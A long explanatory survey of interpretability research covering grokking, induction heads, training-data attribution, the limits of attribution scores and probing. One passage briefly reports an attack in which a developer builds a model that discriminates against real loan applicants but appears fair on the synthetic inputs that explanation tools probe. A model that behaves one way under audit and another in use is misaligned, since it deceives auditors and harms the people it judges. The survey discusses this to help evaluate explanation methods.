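Training a large model can involve a huge number of small updates, so researchers must choose which moments to examine. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) propose concentrating on phase transitions, short periods in which a network's internal structure changes abruptly. They call the approach developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an animal's body by following the key steps from the embryo. Individual mice differ, but their organs fit together in the same way, and Hoogland and colleagues hope that structures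 also recur across networks.

Another argument for studying training is safety. Hoogland and colleagues hope that developers could detect a dangerous capability as it forms, and then prevent it or stop the training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares analysing a finished model to an autopsy, which finds the cause only after the fact. In a comment on Hoogland and colleagues' essay, johnswentworth argues that transitions would matter for safety even if most of a model's knowledge formed gradually, because outsiders can see where a model's behaviour is heading between transitions but lose that warning during one.

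Hoogland and colleagues list several ways their proposal could fail. Few important structures may form in transitions, or transitions may be too frequent to sort. A single transition might involve most of the network, or researchers might understand each transition separately but be unable to combine the results.

To detect transitions, they turn to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory describes an ideal form of statistical inference, and its link to how networks actually train is still partly conjecture. One of its measures changes at points in training where known structures form. However, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have found these matches only after training and have not yet used the measure to predict a transition.

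### Modular addition

Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can apply any post-hoc method to it. McGrath and colleagues, for example, trained probes on successive versions of AlphaZero. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, first worked out the whole algorithm of a small trained network, then looked for that algorithm in earlier checkpoints.

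The network's task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network was a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Besides MLP blocks, a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it on the other pairs.

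The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

To see how the finished network added, they examined its weights and activations and found that it turns numbers into angles:

```
angle of a     = w·a,  with w = 2πk/113
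cos(w(a + b))  = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b))  = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
score of c     = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five values of k
```

With k = 1, the number 100 corresponds to 100/113 of a full turn and 50 to 50/113. They add up to 150/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 37/113. The cosine in the last line reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate answer c is 37.

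A single value of k would make the right answer hard to pick out, since 36 would get 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total score of 5 and 36 gets about −2, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one value of k usually scores much lower at others.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with interventions, and the results are unusually good evidence that it matches what the network computes. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

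Knowing the algorithm made it possible to measure how much of it each checkpoint contained. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when it can use only the algorithm's five frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training pairs when it cannot use those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

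| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network had been building the algorithm for about 8,000 epochs before its test accuracy jumped at around epoch 10,000. The test results alone would not have revealed this earlier learning. The jump came when the network lost the memorised answers, and the likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that continually pulls all the weights towards zero. The algorithm needs less total weight than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. The networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some similar restraint.

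But no one can use these measures to foresee the jump, because the researchers had to study the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

Later work also showed that their algorithm isn't the only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes experiments by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock" and found networks that had learned a different one, the "pizza". Some networks contained several algorithms in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers also found different circuits when they changed the training settings.

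An account that covers many models therefore depends on finding the right level of description. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models across sizes and checkpoints, in which the general mechanisms stayed the same but the neurons involved kept changing. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" would then be too specific to be worth explaining.

### Induction heads

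*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind on language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs" last time and makes that token more probable.

This normally takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that mark. To check that heads copy patterns rather than just recall familiar phrases, the researchers tested them on repeated sequences of random tokens.

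They suspected that induction heads produce much of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

```
in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token
```

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a typical text, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during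 the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The change made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always come before "Dursley".

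Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine their layers, which could help in many ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single attention head could see each token together with the one before it. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and models with more layers acquired it earlier than they had without the change. No experiment on a finished model could have given this evidence about how the ability develops.

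They also removed induction heads from small, fully trained models. In models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not repeat this on their large models, some of which had only 15 checkpoints, so they described the evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

This caution was justified. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using the more common meaning of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function vector heads hurt in-context learning about as little as removing random heads.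 Removing function vector heads hurt it much more.

On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads still mattered more in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed with size. The Olsson result holds up for that measure, but it doesn't explain how large models learn from examples. Across the training checkpoints, many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

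*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) extends the idea of copying by identifying heads that copy whole concepts made up of several tokens.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, come closer to the first of the three abilities. They found that the timing depends mainly on the batch size B, which is the number of passages the model sees before each update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each passage:

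```
updates before induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)
tokens before induction heads form  = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38
```

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size means the heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

The formula's values had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This is a close match, but Aoyama and colleagues appear to have fitted the formula to the same runs, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the formula would predict new runs. A formula of this kind can also be accurate without anyone knowing why it holds.

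An experiment with 60 small models trained on generated text comes closer to explaining why induction heads form. The texts differed in how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. When either value was too low, induction heads did not form. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. This makes sense, since a model gains little from copying the token that came next last time if a different one usually comes next this time.

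Models whose heads formed earlier did not always end with a lower loss. As Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a point and then got worse.

### Data attribution

Checkpoints show when a structure formed, but not which training examples were responsible for it. Researchers use data attribution to find those examples. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, they remove one example, retrain the model and record how the output changes. Testing every example in a training set of a million would take a million further training runs.

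Influence functions avoid the retraining. They start from the idea that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. If one example counted slightly more, the weights would shift until the pulls balanced again. Barez and colleagues derive the size of that shift:

```
influence of z on the weights  = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
influence of z on an output    = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
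effect of removing z           ≈ −(1/n) · influence
```

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, and ∇M is the gradient of the output, both with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the loss gradient changes as the weights change. Removing one of the n training examples reduces its coefficient in the training loss from 1/n to 0.

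Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss for each number z is (θ − z)²/2, training sets θ to the mean, which is 3. Without the 6, the mean would be 1.5.

In the influence approximation, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the influence is 3. The predicted effect of removing the 6 is −1/3 × 3 = −1, which would move the estimate from 3 to 2. Removing it actually moves the estimate to 1.5.

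The prediction is too small because it is calculated as if every reduction in the weight of the 6 moved the mean as much as the first small one, when later reductions move it more. For the mean of n numbers, the true effect is n/(n − 1) times the prediction, so the error shrinks with more data and is only about 0.1% with 1,000 numbers.

Developers usually stop training a neural network before the loss reaches a minimum, and H often has no usable inverse. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal. The score then estimates how the weights would respond if they also had to stay near their present values and keep the model's other predictions roughly the same. With further approximations, researchers can use the method on language models with billions of parameters.

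Influence functions can also find training examples that a text search would miss. Barez and colleagues traced a model's Chinese translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. One of the influential examples was a text about a singer's career, with each English sentence followed by a Chinese version. It shared no sentence with the output, but it may have helped the model learn to translate.

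TracIn follows the training run itself. Each time the model trains on an example, its weights move a little, and that changes the loss on a test example. TracIn estimates these changes from gradients and adds them up:

```
TracIn(z, test) = Σ η · (∇L(test) · ∇L(z))   over the saved checkpoints
```

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on the test example, so z gets a positive score. The method does not need H, but it uses a limited number of checkpoints to represent the whole run.

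Datamodels return to retraining, but use the same set of models to score every training example. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts the output on one test input based on which examples each subset included. Each example's coefficient is its score for that test input. TRAK estimates similar scores with less computation, using only a few trained models.

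### Retraining in general and one particular run

The importance of a training example can mean either how much the output would change, on average, if someone retrained the model without it, or how much the example contributed in the one run that produced this model. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

The numbers 1, 2 and 6 show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose training starts with an estimate of 0, uses each number once, and moves the estimate halfway towards it each time. In the order 1, 2, 6, the estimate goes to 0.5, 1.25 and finally 3.625. Without the 6 it would have stopped at 1.25, so this run owes the 6 an increase of 2.375. In the order 6, 2, 1, the final estimate is 1.75, and without the 6 it would have been 1, so that run owes the 6 only 0.75. The average over all six possible orders is 1.5. (It is a coincidence that this matches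 the change in the mean.)

Datamodels estimate a document's average effect across training runs, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to keep it for the next model. Someone investigating why an existing model leaked a phone number needs to know about the run that produced that model. TracIn comes closer to describing that specific run, though it doesn't account for how an early change would have altered the rest of training.

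The order of training data also matters in language models. The Pythia team predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. They found no such effect in their first experiments, but Biderman and colleagues report that later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

A single score per example can also miss how examples affect each other. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues of how language models memorise personal information. When the researchers added one person's information to the training data, the model memorised about 7.5 times as much of other people's. Deleting personal information could also make the model memorise more of what remained. A developer who deletes the document with the highest score may therefore cause the model to leak other personal information.

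### Three techniques behind many methods

Some of these calculations resemble those used for input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution to inputs, to training data and to a model's internal components, such as neurons and attention heads. It finds that all three rely on the same techniques: changing something and observing the effect (perturbation), computing gradients, and fitting a linear approximation.

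| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one thing | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing, which alters activations |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients at one point | Gradient | Influence functions | Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of altering activations |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
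| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

The first two rows are both forms of perturbation, and the next two both use gradients.

Leave-one-out and occlusion both work by removing one item at a time, so they can share a fault. Occlusion gives no credit to two inputs when either one would be enough. Similarly, leave-one-out can give almost no credit to two copies of a training document, since the model could learn the same thing from the copy that remains.

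LIME and datamodels both fit a linear model to a list of ones and zeros, but people use them to answer different questions. In LIME, a zero stands for a word missing from the prompt, while in datamodels it stands for a missing training example. If a chatbot insults a user, LIME can identify the words in the prompt that triggered the insult, and datamodels can identify the training documents the model learned it from.

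## Do attribution scores say how the output would change?

People who ask why a model gave an output often also want to know what would change it. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to do before applying again, and a radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output the model has already given, and their scores often don't predict how the model's output would change if the input changed.

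### An input where every score is zero

On the input (1, 0, 1), the small network outputs 0. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give every input feature a score of zero. The sum inside h1 is 2 − 3 = −1, and the ReLU turns this and nearby sums into 0, so the gradient is zero. For occlusion, the output stays at 0 when x1 or x3 is switched off, and x2 is already off. Shapley values compare only inputs with x2 off, all of which give 0. On the line that integrated gradients follows, the sum is 2α − 3, which never rises above −1, so the gradient is zero all along it.

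Yet setting x2 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, and x2 is the only feature here that can change the output by itself. A user who took its score of zero to mean "changing this makes no difference" would be wrong.

A defender of these methods can reply that the user chose the wrong baseline. x2 has the same value in the input as in the baseline, so comparing the two can't reveal its effect. Someone who wants to know why the output isn't 1 should choose a baseline with an output of 1, such as (1, 1, 1). On the line from this baseline to the input (1, 0, 1), x2 equals 1 − α and the sum inside h1 is 1 − 2α, which is positive for the first half of the line. The gradient for x2 is 2 on that half and 0 on the rest, so it averages 1. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in x2, −1, so x2 scores −1. Its Shapley value is also −1, and both methods give x1 and x3 zero. These scores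 are right, since changing x2 from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1.

The reply works here because only one feature differs from the baseline, so its score equals the whole difference between the two outputs. But running the network once on (1, 1, 1) would have shown the same difference. When several features differ, the scores can mislead again. On the input (0, 0, 1), with the same baseline of (1, 1, 1), x1 and x2 each score −0.5, although changing either one alone to 1 leaves the output at 0.

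### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that larger models have the same problem. Its theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The scores from a complete method add up to the output minus the baseline output (or the average baseline output, if there are several baselines). With a linear method, if the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

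The theorems also assume that a feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

Three models with a single feature show the idea of the proof:

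```
A(x) = x/2
B(x) = min(x, 3 − x)
C(x) = max(x/2, 1 − x)
```

If the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

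A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. A and C behave identically near x = 2 but have different scores, and C's score of zero doesn't mean that its output doesn't depend on x. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because when a model uses only one feature, that feature must get the score it would have by itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. They then imagine a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. *Specificity* is the user's lowest probability of being right among all the models for which "rises" is true, and *sensitivity* is the lowest probability among those for which "falls" is true. However the user reads the scores,

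```
specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1
```

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one who always answers "rises" gets 1 + 0 = 1. A user who reads the scores is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls this unsurprising, on the grounds that nobody should expect linear scores to capture a highly non-linear model. But A, B and C have at most two straight pieces each, so the problem doesn't require much complexity. (*Sum-of-Parts* has its own proof that scores for single features fail on some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.)

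Model C is a counterexample to an interpretation that researchers have relied on. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. That may have been true of those rules, but the scores alone couldn't show it.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorems describe the worst case, and attribution scores might work better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wine measurements, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they used the attribution scores to guess whether raising the feature would give a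 higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they only use the model's behaviour near the input, which the questions were about. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The image tests were about single pixels, which few users would ask about, so they are weaker evidence about scores for larger patches.

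The gradient is also guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in the input, while complete and linear methods are not. For model B, the gradient at x = 2 is −1, which correctly indicates that the output falls as x increases. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, as the example of the small network at (1, 0, 1) showed.

The theorems leave a simpler approach standing. Someone who wants to know whether a feature affects an output can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random trials of this kind never raise a false alarm, and that the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

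```
sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n
```

Here n is the number of trials, δ is the largest change allowed, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials detect an effect at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials. The approach therefore suits a user with a well-defined question better than a user who wants a general picture of the model.

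### Sanity checks for saliency maps

An attribution score that hardly depends on the model can't predict how the model's output would change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers' saliency maps changed when the classifiers did. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer alone or cumulatively from the output layer down. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real ones.

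The gradient changed a lot in both tests, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which scores image regions using one of the network's late layers. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed almost the same whatever the researchers did to the weights. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backprop, failed in the same way. The maps from both failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

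When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird in a photo, presumably because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the researchers took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

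Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already made this point in reply to an earlier version of the work. They objected that the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels whose score was zero only because they matched the baseline. With both problems corrected, the integrated-gradients maps for random and trained networks were uncorrelated.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blame the choice of images. If a photo shows one object in the middle, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so we learn little about a method when its maps for trained and random networks look similar. They put pairs of photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular list of five classes. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photos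 for a random one, so it passed the sanity check.

Another objection to randomisation checks is that random noise passes them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as the usual measure allows. They also note that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers ignore should remain irrelevant. In their own test, they covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backprop's scores matched these effects better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. This test comes closer to measuring how the output would change, but a map that merely outlines objects might also do well on it, because covering an object usually changes the output.

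Researchers still use the sanity checks, but with more caution. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test but drops the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Randomising the last three layers of a network left the pixel rankings in one method's maps almost unchanged, with a correlation of about 1.00, but a measure of visual similarity gave only 0.45 to 0.56.

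### When methods disagree

A user who can't tell which method to trust may try several and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. Nearly all knew that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, but most wanted the same features to rank highest, in the same order and with the same signs.

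Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. On a network that used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they tended to put the features in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

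In a separate survey, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent, and that its explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is poor evidence of what the model computes. Fourteen of these people had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two measured how well the explanations matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore comes from 12 of 14 people.

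Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For model B at x = 2, the gradient is −1 and integrated gradients gives +1, and both are correct. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against the denial in the second. The interviewee trusted only the first, but both might have been accurate answers to different questions.

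The pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On the data about defendants, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes near the input, while the other two multiply slopes by the input's distance from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. They recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and have run for long enough before treating a disagreement as real.

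A single method can also give different rankings when developers retrain a model. If two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models from different training runs may rely mostly on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking in such cases can be faithful (correct about each model), stable (the same across training runs) and complete (ranking every pair of features). After updating its model, a bank may therefore have to reverse what it told a customer about which of two correlated features mattered more.

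### Baselines unlike anything in training

Many attribution methods run the model on inputs unlike its training data. Integrated gradients often starts from an all-black image, which was probably not among an image classifier's training examples. SHAP may combine one applicant's age with another's employment history and produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model still produces an output for such inputs, but it wasn't trained to give sensible outputs for them.

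Suppose x1 and x3 are always equal in the data, and a model outputs x1 when they are equal and x2 when they differ. On every real input, its output is x1. But for the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. All the credit for x2 comes from combinations such as (1, 1, 0), which never occur. Occlusion gives every feature zero, because removing any one feature leaves the output at 1. Neither result would help someone predict how the output changes for real inputs.

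A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate. An auditor who relied on those methods would see explanations that made the model look fair.

Researchers can fill in absent features with realistic values from a generative model, but they then have to check the generative model too. Using realistic values can also result in credit for a feature that the explained model ignores, as happened with SHAP and x3. Researchers can instead train a model on inputs with parts missing, but the scores then explain that model rather than the original.

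### Scores as answers to a narrower question

Sarpong and Commey trace many of these problems to unstated assumptions. They call dependence on the baseline "the correct behaviour", as long as researchers report it and don't present the scores as the only possible ones. The misreadings they list include the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. On this view, SHAP and integrated gradients are sound, and the impossibility theorems count only against a way of using them.

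This seems right, and sometimes the narrower question is the one that matters. An insurer that has to explain why a customer pays $200 more than average can use Shapley values to divide the $200 fairly among the customer's features. The division does not predict what the customer would pay after moving house. But a customer could easily read it as a prediction, and the study of clinical trials suggests that experts make the same mistake.

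Oh (2024) gives a more philosophical defence in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Like Lipton, Oh points out that people's accounts of their own decisions are often inaccurate, and adds that scientists learn a lot from deliberately simplified theories. Oh argues that approximate explanations of a model can also produce knowledge, as long as researchers state their limits and test them. The defence explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, so anyone relying on it has to show first that the scores beat chance for the purpose at hand.

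### Testing scores for one use

One way to do that is to treat the scores as predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, due to Yeh and colleagues, which compares the change that the scores imply with the change that actually occurs:

```
infidelity = average of (implied change − actual change)²
```

When a user removes some features by setting them from 1 to 0, the implied change is the sum of their scores. For the small network at (1, 1, 1), the infidelity depends on which features the user removes:

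| Scores for (x1, x2, x3) | One feature removed, chosen at random | All three removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: (2, 2, 0) | 0.67 | 9 |
| Occlusion: (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0 |

Occlusion scores exactly predict how the output changes when a single feature is removed, and Shapley values and integrated gradients sum to the exact change when all features are removed. For very slight changes, the gradient is the best predictor. The best method therefore depends on which changes the user cares about.

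*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) runs a test of this kind on a network that forecasts grocery sales. For an item that was nearly always on promotion, the SHAP-style scores of all the promotion inputs summed to almost zero, which falsely suggested that promotions did not affect the forecast. Kechyn instead reveals groups of inputs to the network one at a time and records how much each group changes the forecast. These contributions are real changes in the output, but they depend on the order in which the groups are revealed. In the small network, whichever of x1 and x2 was revealed second would get all the credit.

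Kechyn also masked inputs in order of their scores for 30 series of sales figures. The forecasts changed faster than when the order was random, though random order is a weak baseline. The average advantage was 0.22, but the standard deviation across series was 0.24, so the scores may be of little use for some products.

A lender that wants to use attribution scores to advise rejected applicants could set a higher standard. It would first list changes that applicants can really make, such as paying off a credit card, along with anything else in the application that would change as a result. For several hundred rejected applicants, it would record which change it would recommend based on the scores, and only then run the model on the altered applications. It could compare how often the recommended change leads to a loan with the success rates of a change picked at random and of the best change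 found by trying them directly with the same number of model runs.

When a model has few features, changing the inputs and rerunning the model would be hard to beat. For SHAP on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 combinations of features with 100 reference examples each, or about 50,000 model runs for one explanation. Trying 20 values for each of ten features takes 200 runs. A photo or a long document has too many possible changes to try them all, and attribution scores could help choose which to try first.

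## Does a model use the concepts found inside it?

The small network encodes x3 without using it. A probe on its second hidden unit, h2, predicts x3 with 100% accuracy, but deleting h2 leaves the output unchanged on all eight inputs.

Probe accuracy can even be lower for a concept that affects the output than for one that doesn't. A probe on h1 alone predicts x1 correctly in only six of the eight cases, but deleting h1 changes the output whenever x1 and x2 are both on.

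### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A high score may also come from what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

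```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scored 97.3% on the real task, a tenth of a point more than the linear probe, but it could memorise almost any set of tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same size scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

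Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but argues against using control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best possible probe for the task only memorises each word's tag. A probe that is bad at memorising words might still be good at learning grammar.

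Some later research omits such controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) criticizes this omission in work on directions computed as the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. It compares a shuffled-label control with a random-direction control and finds that their scores differ more in spread than in average. A probe that beats the average random direction may therefore still score within the range that chance can produce.

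### Concepts that a task does not need

Good controls can show that a network encodes a concept, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

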